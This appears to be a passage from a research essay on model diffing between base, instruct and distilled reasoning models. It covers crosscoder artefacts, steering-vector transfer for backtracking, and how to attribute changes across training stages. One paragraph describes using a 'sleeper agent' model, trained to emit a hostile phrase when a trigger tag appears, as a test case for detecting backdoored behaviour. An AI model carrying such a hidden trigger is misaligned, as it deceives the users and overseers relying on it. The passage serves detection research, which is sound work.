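The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores a concept that both models have as two exclusive features, one for each model, instead of one shared feature. With directions of length 1, the penalty is *f*(1 + 1) for the shared feature and *f* + *f* for the exclusive pair, so it doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

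To see how common the artefacts are, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. They checked these labels with a method they call latent scaling, which calculates the multiple of each feature's direction that best fits each model's activations. The label is correct if the base model's multiple is close to zero, and wrong if the two models' multiples are similar. Most of the 3,176 features failed this check.

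To fix this, they replace the penalty with a limit called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This limit doesn't push the length of a direction towards zero. Most of the features that this version labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed the check. The labels also predicted behaviour better. The researchers added the most chat-specific half of these features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the opening tokens of the reply, this closed 50 percent of the gap from the chat model's own predictions, while adding the least specific half closed only 6 percent. With the original penalty, the half with the highest shares did no better than the other half.

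*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, addresses a different problem, the difficulty of interpreting exclusive features. In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, in contexts with no obvious connection. They suggest that this happens because features compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to reduce the total error by a similar amount. They therefore reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 places for features that must be identical in both models, and applied only a fifth to a tenth of the usual penalty to these features.

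They then tested the change on two models with a known difference. One was a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a certain tag appeared. Most of its exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90 percent of them related to the phrase or the tag. Distilled reasoning models have no such known difference to check results against, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect different computations in the two models or only superficial differences in representation.

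Baek and Tegmark used the original penalty, so some of their distinctive features may also exist in the base model. Some features at the base end were also active in reasoning contexts. They believe these features only respond to the word "wait", and the failure to steer the base model supports this. But latent decoupling would also produce a matching pair of features, one at each end. Latent scaling on their crosscoders could distinguish the two explanations.

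Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, and neither remedy solves this problem. This is a serious limitation for studying reasoning, because distillation might have taught a model when to check its work without teaching it how.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares a base model with the reasoning model trained from it. Its method, constructive model diffing, adds a few interpretable parts to the base model to try to reproduce the reasoning model, then measures how much of the reasoning model's improvement over the base model is recovered.

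The first part is a list of reasoning behaviours. The researchers had each reasoning model answer about 12,000 exam questions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the roughly 430,000 averages, and the final versions had only 5 to 15 features. A language model then read the sentences that activated each feature most and named the feature, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Computation". For one 7B model, a person independently labelled the 15 categories and fully or partly agreed with the language model on 14.

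The second part is a steering vector for each category, which the researchers fitted to the base model. They ran the base model over text that the reasoning model had written and stopped at each point where the base model predicted a different next token. They classified each point with the autoencoder, then adjusted that category's vector until adding it made the reasoning model's token more likely. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to add the vector at each point.

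In the resulting hybrid, the base model does the writing while the reasoning model runs alongside it. If both models would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's state, and the base model writes the next token with that category's vector added. The measure of success is

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

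where each term is the accuracy of that model. On MATH-500, for example, the base Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 39.1, its hybrid 55.2 and its reasoning descendant 58.6, so the hybrid recovered about 83 percent of the gap.

The table gives accuracies on MATH-500, except in the last column, which gives the average recovery on a grade-school test, MATH-500 and 1,000 other problems from MATH. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a series that other researchers trained from Qwen2.5 base models using only reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B is Qwen's own reasoning model, trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

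| Reasoning model | Parent used | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
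| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The four ORZ models average about 76 percent, and DeepSeek's four average about 8.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives 11 percent for distilled models, which matches the results only if QwQ is included. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

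Control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B support the first half of this. The full method recovered about 77 percent on two tests. Choosing the categories at random reduced this to 20 to 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. Some of the recovery may still come from better-formatted answers. About three in ten of the interventions for ORZ-0.5B were in the category "Answer Declarations", and a base model gets no credit for its reasoning if it never states its answer clearly.

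### Whether the parents explain the gap

The table pairs every distilled model with its correct parent, but the distilled and ORZ models don't always share a parent. At 1.5B, DeepSeek started from the mathematical base and ORZ from the general base. The mathematical base scored 66.5 on MATH-500 before any distillation, more than ORZ-1.5B reached after its training. A vector that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B plan its steps could help that model a lot but have no effect on a model that already plans them. The difference in recovery at this size could therefore come from the parents, the training methods or both.

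Both 32B models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the choice of parent can't explain why the hybrid gained 20.7 points in one case and only 5.4 in the other. The two models' base scores were also nearly equal, and their final scores were close.

The starting checkpoints complicate the paper's smaller claim that recovery among distilled models grows with size because larger base models can already do more of what the teacher demonstrates. Of the two distilled models with no recovery, one came from a mathematical base and the other from Llama. The two with some recovery came from general Qwen2.5 bases, and they recovered almost the same amount although one is more than twice as large. Model family and earlier training explain the pattern about as well as size does.

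Differences in wording could also explain the gap at 32B, without any new mechanisms. The researchers fitted their vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own writing, so its wording probably stays close to the base model's. DeepSeek's distilled models learned another model's wording, and much of the vectors' capacity may have gone to imitating it. On MATH-500, 82 percent of the interventions for the 14B distilled model were in a category for restating the problem. The hybrid for the 32B distilled model also needed steering on about 23 percent of tokens, compared with 12 percent for ORZ-32B. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery could reflect the limits of their vectors.

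*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as a sequence of switches between a few internal states. It reports that transplanting a reasoning model's dynamics into a base model improves performance on hard problems. The models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The abstract calls the comparison models "base counterparts", the same ambiguous wording as in Baek and Tegmark's paper, so a reader should check which checkpoints were used before attributing the result to reasoning training.

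### Moving one direction from parent to child

Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They asked whether the distilled Llama-8B model's tendency to backtrack depends on something already in Llama-3.1-8B.

They had the distilled model write reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. They then ran both the distilled model and its parent over these traces. At layer 10 of each model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began and subtracted the average over the whole set of sentences:

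**v** = (average before backtracking) − (overall average)

This gave one vector from each model. Taking the activations from before the event makes it more likely that the vector represents something that leads to backtracking, rather than the word "wait" itself.

When Ward and colleagues added the parent's vector to the distilled model as it wrote, the model backtracked far more, about as much as it did with its own vector. Neither vector made the parent backtrack. Adding the average activation, or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, had much less effect on the distilled model. Adding random noise also made it write "Wait" somewhat more often, but they did not investigate why.

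The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Some similarity is expected, since the models share most of their training and read identical text. The successful transfer is stronger evidence, because the distilled model responded to a vector computed without its own activations.

The conclusion depends on using the actual starting checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B. Ward and colleagues found the vector in that model, so it existed before DeepSeek's training began. If they had found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead, Meta's instruction tuning could have created it.

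The parent's failure to backtrack is harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting how often a model wrote "wait" or "hmm". These words are typical of DeepSeek-R1's style, and the parent might reconsider a step without using them. The count is also a rough measure in the distilled model. Ward and colleagues read the sentences it picked out and found that about 83 percent were real backtracking. Against GPT-4o's judgments, the count's precision was 63 percent without steering and 48 percent with strong steering, so part of the apparent increase may be extra uses of "wait" without backtracking.

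The vector is at most one part of the mechanism. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", which suggests it represents something more abstract. But it is present to some degree throughout ordinary text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues studied only one distilled model and describe the result as an existence proof.

This result seems to conflict with constructive model diffing, which found that distillation installs new mechanisms and recovered nothing for the same pair of models. Both can be right if the parent already represents situations that call for backtracking but doesn't act on them. Distillation would then have added the backtracking response and left the representation largely unchanged, so a vector added to the parent would have no backtracking response to trigger.

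### What arrives together with the reasoning

Even between a distilled model and its actual starting checkpoint, the difference mixes methods of reasoning with the teacher's style, a new conversation format and, for some models, longer texts. None of the three studies fully separates these.

Many of the differences a crosscoder finds can come from the conversation format alone. In the improved crosscoder for Gemma, 40 percent of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens brought the base model's predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. A crosscoder for a distilled model could likewise produce many features for DeepSeek's turn markers and the tokens around its thinking section. These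 features would be real effects of distillation but would have little to do with how the model reasons. A researcher can set them aside by checking which tokens activate each feature.

Style is harder to remove. Baek and Tegmark found their features through words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and Ward and colleagues measured their effect the same way. Running the models on solutions by people who check their work without using these words would help test for this. If a self-reflection feature is inactive on those solutions, it probably represents the phrasing, whereas activity would be much stronger evidence that it represents reasoning.

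Training on longer texts may account for some of the changes in the 1.5B and 7B models. Keeping each trace within the parent's 4,096-token window doesn't undo what the distilled model learned from the longer samples.

These checks can rule out some explanations for a particular feature. But it would take a new training run to show what the same starting checkpoint would have become if DeepSeek had trained it on answers of the same length, voice and format but with poor reasoning.

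## Separating lineage from reasoning training with several checkpoints or new training

A researcher who can download the Qwen2.5 family can measure every public model between DeepSeek's 7B distilled model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and estimate what each stage of training contributed to the gap. These estimates are limited because the released models come from a handful of training runs that nobody designed as an experiment. Better estimates require new training runs, or a model family whose developer has published a checkpoint from every stage.

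### Measuring every stage

With the released 7B models, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a quantity that she can measure on each model separately, such as how well a probe can tell that a solution is about to go back and check a step.
2. Collect texts by the models and by people, none longer than the 4,096 tokens that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle.
3. Turn each text into token numbers once, without control tokens, and feed the same numbers to all five models.
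4. Train a separate probe for each model by the same procedure, and score it on problems that played no part in training the probe.
5. Subtract the scores to get *D*, *M*, *I* and *J*, the changes that came with distillation, mathematics pretraining and the two instruct tunings.

The earlier example used invented scores for four models. The table adds an invented fifth, for the mathematical instruct model.

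| Model | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.70 |

These scores give *D* = 0.10, *M* = 0.25, *I* = 0.05 and *J* = 0.06. Qwen's own tuning of the mathematical base raised the score by 0.06 (*J*) without any samples from DeepSeek-R1, so perhaps more than half of *D* would have come from any training that teaches this checkpoint to answer mathematical questions.

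The test problems should be written after January 2025, when DeepSeek released the models, because a distilled model can respond differently to questions it saw in training. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four-fifths of the s1 collection and held back the rest. When the distilled model answered questions from its training set, it assigned near-certain probability to more of the tokens it wrote. A score based on the probabilities of the first 300 tokens separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's distillation set isn't public, so a researcher who uses older problems may measure the model's familiarity with them and count it as part of *D*.

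She also needs error bars. If each score has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between two unrelated scores has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. The estimate for *D* would then be clearly above zero, but the estimates for *I* and *J* would not. She can reduce the error by subtracting scores problem by problem before averaging, which cancels the effect of problems that are hard for every model.

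These error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. DeepSeek released one 7B model from one run, and a second run on the same samples in a different order might have produced a somewhat different network. The label on *M* is also uncertain because Qwen probably started the mathematical model from a checkpoint it never released.

### Why distances don't add up

The subtraction in step 5 doesn't work for the distance between two models' activations, which many studies report instead of scores.

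Suppose one stage of training moves an activation by 3 units and the next moves it by 4 units in a perpendicular direction. The total distance is 5, not 7, by Pythagoras. If the second change had pointed the same way as the first, the distance would have been 7, and if it had pointed the opposite way, 1. In general, for two changes **x** and **y**,

‖**x** + **y**‖² = ‖**x**‖² + ‖**y**‖² + 2 **x** · **y**

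The last term depends on the angle between the changes, which the two lengths don't determine. So if the distilled model is 5 units from the instruct model and 3 units from its own starting checkpoint, a researcher can't conclude that distillation explains three-fifths of the difference.

She can get shares that do add up by keeping the changes as vectors. Let **t** be the whole difference between the distilled and the instruct model's activations at one token, and **u** the same vector scaled to length 1. Writing **D**, **M** and **I** for the three changes as vectors,

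**D** · **u** + **M** · **u** − **I** · **u** = ‖**t**‖

Each product measures how far a change goes in the direction of the total. In the example, the change of length 3 contributes 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and the change of length 4 contributes 4 × 4/5 = 3.2, for a total of 5. The products leave out any part of a change that is at right angles to the total. Distillation could therefore alter an activation a great deal and still get a share of zero, so she should also report the length of **D**.

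### Why the shares depend on the order

Even with single scores, an estimate of *D* holds only for the checkpoint that DeepSeek started from. To see why, suppose DeepSeek had also distilled the general base, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same samples, and the resulting model had scored 0.55. No such model exists, but with it the researcher could fill in a table of all four combinations.

| | Without distillation | With distillation |
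|---|---|---|
| General base | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical base | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Distillation adds 0.20 to the general base but only 0.10 to the mathematical one. Mathematical training likewise adds 0.25 before distillation and 0.15 after it. The two stages together add 0.35, but distillation's share is 0.20 if it is counted first and 0.10 if it is counted second. Statisticians call this dependence of one stage's effect on the other an interaction, and its size here is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10.

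Averaging over the two orders would give 0.15 for distillation and 0.20 for mathematics, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't describe any actual training run. The effect of DeepSeek's run was 0.10, because the mathematics training came first. The effect of the samples on an ordinary base model would be 0.20, but the released 7B models aren't enough to measure it.

Some interactions between training stages come only from the scale used to report scores. Suppose each of two stages multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. A model that starts at 50 percent reaches 80 percent after one stage and about 94 percent after both. The second stage adds less than half as many percentage points as the first, although both have the same effect on the odds. This distortion is greater when scores are near 0 or 100 percent.

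### How far distillation moved a 32B model

At 32B there is no mathematical branch, so a researcher needs only three models to separate *D* from *I*. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compares the general base Qwen2.5-32B with its instruct version, DeepSeek's distilled version and an unnamed reasoning version, which may be QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained from the same base.

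They took 100 codes for medical procedures and wrote two short texts about each: a question asking what the code means and a statement giving the answer. They ran each model on the two texts separately. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the model's last-token activation and the base model's for the same text, then averaged over the 100 codes. The table gives the results for each third of the network's 64 layers.

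| Version | Text | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Questions | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
| Instruct | Statements | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | Questions | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| Reasoning | Statements | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Distilled | Questions | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Distilled | Statements | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.892 |

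The distilled model diverges most from the base, and more on questions than on statements. Its lowest similarity to the base is 0.634, on questions at layer 36. DeepSeek's distillation and Qwen's instruction tuning both started from this base, so distillation changed the activations more on these texts. The learning rate was again much higher for distillation, which is consistent with the larger change.

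The size of a model's change from its base is a poor measure of how much reasoning it has learned. The unnamed reasoning model stayed nearly as close to the base as the instruct model did, and it was more accurate than the distilled model on medical codes. Some of the distilled model's extra distance may come from the high learning rate or from learning another model's phrasing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that later training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts unchanged. The figures support this better for the instruct model than for the distilled one, whose similarity on statements (0.892) is lower than the instruct model's on questions (0.966). A simpler possible explanation for the difference between questions and statements is that a model trained to respond prepares a reply at the end of a question and has less to compute at the end of a statement.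 Placing the same questions in the middle of a longer passage would help show which explanation is right.

The table doesn't determine how similar the distilled and instruct models are. A cosine of 0.808 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.966 to about 15 degrees. If these were the angles for one activation, the angle between the distilled and instruct models could be anywhere from 21 to 51 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine from 0.93 to 0.63. Only measuring the similarity between the two models directly would narrow the range.

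The same project also tested how often the models picked the right description of a medical code from four options. The table gives the percentage correct, where each model's answer is the one it gave most often over three runs.

| Prompt | Base | Distilled | Instruct | Distilled − base | Distilled − instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22.1 | 37.5 | 37.9 | +15.4 | −0.4 |
| Answer and explanation | 33.2 | 38.0 | 47.5 | +4.8 | −9.5 |
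| Recall the code's category first | 40.4 | 44.7 | 46.9 | +4.3 | −2.2 |

Distillation appears to have made recall slightly or clearly worse when the distilled model is compared with the instruct model, but it improved recall with every prompt when the comparison is with the starting checkpoint. The 15.4-point gain in the first row probably overstates the improvement. The base model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. The gain shrinks to 4.3 points with the prompt that suits the base model best. The paper warns that comparisons between released versions are observational and don't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

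### A test across DeepSeek's six models

A researcher with access to all six distilled models can check whether an effect comes from distillation or lineage by measuring the difference between each distilled model and its usual instruct comparator. Which pairs show the effect should depend on its cause.

| Cause of the effect | Qwen 1.5B and 7B | Qwen 14B and 32B, Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
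| Distillation | Present | Present | Present |
| Instruction tuning of the comparator | Present | Present | Absent |
| Mathematics pretraining | Present | Absent | Absent |

The 70B pair matters most because its distilled model is usually compared with the checkpoint it was trained from. If the effect appears there, DeepSeek's training alone can produce it. Mathematics pretraining could still have caused most of the effect in the 7B pair.

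A missing effect at 70B is much harder to interpret. It could mean that the instruction tuning of the other comparators caused the effect in the smaller pairs. But the 70B model's size, low learning rate and earlier instruction tuning could also have kept the effect small, and there is no second model in the same class to check against.

The test also can't separate the effect of a mathematical parent from that of size or position settings, because both models with such a parent are small Qwen models. The middle column is more helpful because its Qwen 14B and 32B models share a family but differ in size, while its Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models differ in family and are closer in size. If the effect is about equally strong in all three, neither size nor family is likely to matter much within that range.

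An effect with the same sign in all six pairs would be weaker evidence than the same result from six separate experiments, because the distilled models learned from the same teacher and samples, and Qwen tuned its instruct models by similar methods. The 1 in 32 chance that six coin tosses all come out the same assumes independence, so it doesn't apply to these pairs.

The test works better with the six actual starting checkpoints added, all of which are public. Comparing each distilled model with its starting checkpoint then estimates *D* directly. In five of these pairs, the estimate could include the effect of learning to answer requests, but the 70B model's starting checkpoint could already do that. An effect that appears against all six starting checkpoints is therefore unlikely to come only from the difficulty of prompting a base model.

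Some newer models allow a different control because they can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared three reasoning models with chat models on giving emotional support. The reasoning models scored about two points lower, and the paper originally claimed that tuning for reasoning makes such support worse. A later test switched reasoning on and off in 11 cases and found no effect, so the paper withdrew the claim. It was right to do so, because the original comparison mixed reasoning with every other difference between the models. But the switch tests only the effect of reasoning while a model answers. It would also have shown no difference if reasoning training had changed both modes equally.

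### A two-by-two training experiment

A researcher can train the combinations that no company released. In the basic design's four runs, she starts from either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have the same position settings, and fine-tunes on either reasoning traces or short answers.

| Starting checkpoint | Reasoning traces | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | *BR* | *BS* |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | *IR* | *IS* |

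If the letters also stand for the models' scores, the effect of the traces is *BR* − *BS* when training starts from the base model and *IR* − *IS* when it starts from the instruct model. The difference, (*BR* − *BS*) − (*IR* − *IS*), measures how much the effect depends on the starting checkpoint, an interaction that can't be estimated from the released models.

All four runs must use the same questions. A simple way to ensure this is to make the short version by deleting the long working-out that comes before the final solution in each of the teacher's responses. Both versions then have the same teacher, questions and final solutions. She should also repeat each run with the samples in a different random order, to see how much the result varies by chance.

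The amount of text remains a problem, because a mathematics sample in DeepSeek's set averages about 6,000 tokens and a short answer may have a few hundred. She can match the number of questions or the number of tokens, but not both, so it is best to train one short-answer model each way. A further run could use traces with their steps shuffled or taken from other questions. These have the length and phrasing of real traces without the valid reasoning, so comparing this run with *BR* would come closer to measuring the effect of reasoning itself.

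To study DeepSeek's own 7B model, she would start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and add a control with context extension only. She would train the control on ordinary long documents, such as books and code, with no reasoning traces, matching DeepSeek's sample length, number of tokens and RoPE base. If a long-range attention head changes as much in this control as in the distilled model, the longer texts are enough to explain the change. A change that appears only in the distilled model probably comes from the content of the traces.

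### What existing training runs hold fixed

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) already uses parts of this design. It compares models trained on reasoning traces with models trained on answers only. The models must answer questions from conflicting evidence, or refuse when required. The two kinds of run shared their starting checkpoint, optimizer and almost all their examples. With the shortest prompt, the traces raised answer quality by 11.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The trace runs had 3 to 6 percent more examples, which is unlikely to explain gains of that size. They also had more text per example, and the comparison doesn't show whether this contributed to the gains.

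*Select2Reason* (2025) shows why the training sets being compared need matching questions. The researchers sorted a collection of reasoning examples by length and trained models on the longest, middle or shortest 2, 5 or 10 percent. Models trained on the longest and middle groups improved as the groups grew. Training on the shortest examples did little for scores on one mathematics competition and lowered them on two others. The groups contain different questions, and harder questions tend to get longer traces, so the short group may have done worse because it taught the model less mathematics rather than because its traces were short.

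Another useful control is a model fine-tuned on its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* reports a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on its own correct answers to the MATH training questions, up to eight per question. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 62.6 to only 63.4 percent. Training the same checkpoint on correct answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.2 percent. Since fine-tuning on these questions does little by itself, most of the second gain must come from the content of the answers. Those answers were not noticeably longer and used fewer phrases like "wait" or "alternatively", so counting such phrases would not have revealed what made them better.

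Zhang and colleagues varied the training method in a similar way. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 factual questions that it couldn't answer, then tested it on 208 others that it had also failed. It answered about 1 percent of the test questions after fine-tuning on the given answers, and about 10 percent after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with new ones collected as it improved, raised the score to 9.6 percent. The benefit usually credited to reinforcement learning therefore came mostly from training on the model's fresh attempts, which comparing released models could not have shown.

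### OpenR1-Distill-7B as a partial replication

Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat its distillation exactly, because the training samples aren't public. Hugging Face came close with OpenR1-Distill-7B, which has the same teacher and almost the same starting checkpoint.

| | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RoPE base changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
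| RoPE base | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Samples | 350,000 | 804,745 |
| Subjects | Mathematics, code, science | The same, plus logic and general tasks |
| Passes over the samples | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Initial learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face ran both models on the tests itself. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the gap is less than half a problem. DeepSeek's model is better on MATH-500, and the gaps on the other two tests are small. The roughly 200,000 general samples in DeepSeek's set were therefore not necessary for most of its performance on these tests. Counting repeats, the two models were trained on a similar number of samples, 1.75 million for Hugging Face's (five passes over 350,000) and between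 1.6 and 2.4 million for DeepSeek's (two or three passes).

Before the final run, Hugging Face tried RoPE bases of 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 and found no significant difference in scores. These trials didn't include DeepSeek's value of 10,000, but the two finished models had similar results, which suggests that the lower base did no great harm on these tests. Models with equal scores could still differ internally, such as in how far back their attention reaches.

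The replication is most useful for internal comparisons when studied alongside DeepSeek's model. If the researcher finds a feature that both models have and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lacks, she can set aside DeepSeek's general samples and its unchanged RoPE base as causes. A feature that only one of them has could come from any of the differences in the table. She should also run the starting checkpoint with a RoPE base of 10,000 and again with 300,000. The weights are the same in both runs, so comparing them shows how much difference changing the setting makes before any training.

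Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B* started from the mathematical instruct version with the same RoPE change, but it is not a matched comparison because its training data covered only mathematics, and the learning rate and number of passes over the data also differed. It scored 90.6 on MATH-500, 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 42.4 on GPQA Diamond. Its ten-point deficit in science, on GPQA Diamond, probably comes from the missing science samples and is not evidence that an instruct model is a worse starting point.

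### Distilling reasoning without new knowledge

A teacher's traces contain facts and techniques as well as ways of working. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* tried to separate the two by training a "reasoning-only" model to compare with DeepSeek's.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checkpoint that DeepSeek used at this size. They sampled 256 answers from this base model for each of the 7,500 MATH training questions and dropped the questions it never answered correctly, reasoning that it already had the knowledge to solve the rest. They then used QwQ-32B to generate eight solutions to each remaining question and fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per question.

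The reasoning-only model solved 68 percent of MATH-500, compared with 60 percent for the base. With many attempts, however, its pass@*k* curve fell below the base model's. DeepSeek's 1.5B model stayed ahead of the base throughout. On the 2025 AIME competition, it solved 70.0 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the base solved 56.7 percent and did no better with 512.

The same contrast appears on the hardest problems. The base had solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only model never solved seven of these, and DeepSeek's model never solved two. Luck accounts for some of the losses, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of failing all of the next 256, but seven out of 18 is more than one would expect from luck.

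The paper concludes that distillation lets a model solve new problems only when it teaches the model new knowledge, and that learning reasoning patterns only makes the model succeed more often. If so, part of what a researcher measures as *D* in DeepSeek's models is mathematics that the teacher knew and the student didn't. A feature that is active when the distilled model applies a theorem new to the student might then represent the theorem, even though the feature is active in the middle of a reasoning trace.

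The experiment doesn't isolate knowledge well enough to establish this. The two distilled models had different teachers, and DeepSeek's model was trained on more than 25 times as many samples, covering many more subjects. The filter meant to remove new knowledge also removed very little. The base model had solved 97.2 percent of the training questions at least once, so the researchers dropped only about 210 of the 7,500. Training on all 7,500 would probably have produced a model that behaved in nearly the same way. The remaining questions could also still teach new knowledge, because a teacher can use a technique the student has never seen on a question the student sometimes solves by a cruder method.

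A stronger test would use one teacher and two equally large sets of questions, one that the base model sometimes solves and one that it never solves. The second set would still be harder as well as less familiar, so the researchers would have to check separately which facts the base model had already learned.

### Olmo 3 and models with published stages

With a fully open model family, a researcher can follow the training stage by stage without paying to train the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 7B and 32B models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the data and checkpoints from every stage.

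The Olmo 3 base model was trained in three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and code, and long-context training on another 50 billion (100 billion for the 32B model). Olmo 3 Think was made by fine-tuning the base on examples with long reasoning traces, then applying preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning step resembles DeepSeek's distillation. The 7B model also has an RL-Zero version, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base.

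Olmo 3 Instruct gives short answers without visible reasoning, so it looks like the natural comparator for Olmo 3 Think. But Ettinger and colleagues didn't train it from the base. They started it from the Think model's checkpoint after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. This checkpoint, Think SFT, is therefore the nearest common ancestor of the two finished models, and

Think − Instruct = (Think − Think SFT) − (Instruct − Think SFT)

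Because the model and its instruct comparator both learned from reasoning traces, the difference between them doesn't include the effects of that stage. With DeepSeek's 7B model, the problem is instead that the instruct comparator adds unrelated training to the difference.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the instruct model's answers after fine-tuning were brief and showed no trace of the earlier thinking stage. But when they trained a 7B instruct model with and without that stage, the average score over ten benchmarks was 47.8 with it and 44.5 without. MATH rose from 60.3 to 65.9, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 81.0 to 84.7. The version with the extra stage also had more training, so some of the gain may come from the additional examples.

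The published checkpoints allow much cleaner comparisons.

| What she wants to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Learning from reasoning traces | Think SFT − base |
| Preference tuning and reinforcement learning after that | Think − Think SFT |
| Reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning | RL-Zero − base |
| Training on longer texts | Base − checkpoint after midtraining |

Olmo's base model has already had some reasoning training, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in the midtraining. This is probably why opening an answer with "Okay" raised the base model's mathematics score so sharply in the experiment described earlier. Comparing Think SFT with the base model therefore measures the effect of training on many more traces when the model has already been trained on some. A researcher can avoid this by using the checkpoint from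 before midtraining, but then the difference also includes the effects of everything else in the midtraining data. The long-context comparison has a similar weakness, because that stage changed the mix of texts as well as their length.

Ettinger and colleagues list Marin and Apertus as other families with published data and intermediate checkpoints. Many strong reasoning models come with much less. For example, Qwen never released the base model of Qwen3-32B, so outside researchers cannot compare Qwen3-32B with the checkpoint from which its reasoning training began.

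## Judging a published comparison that used another model

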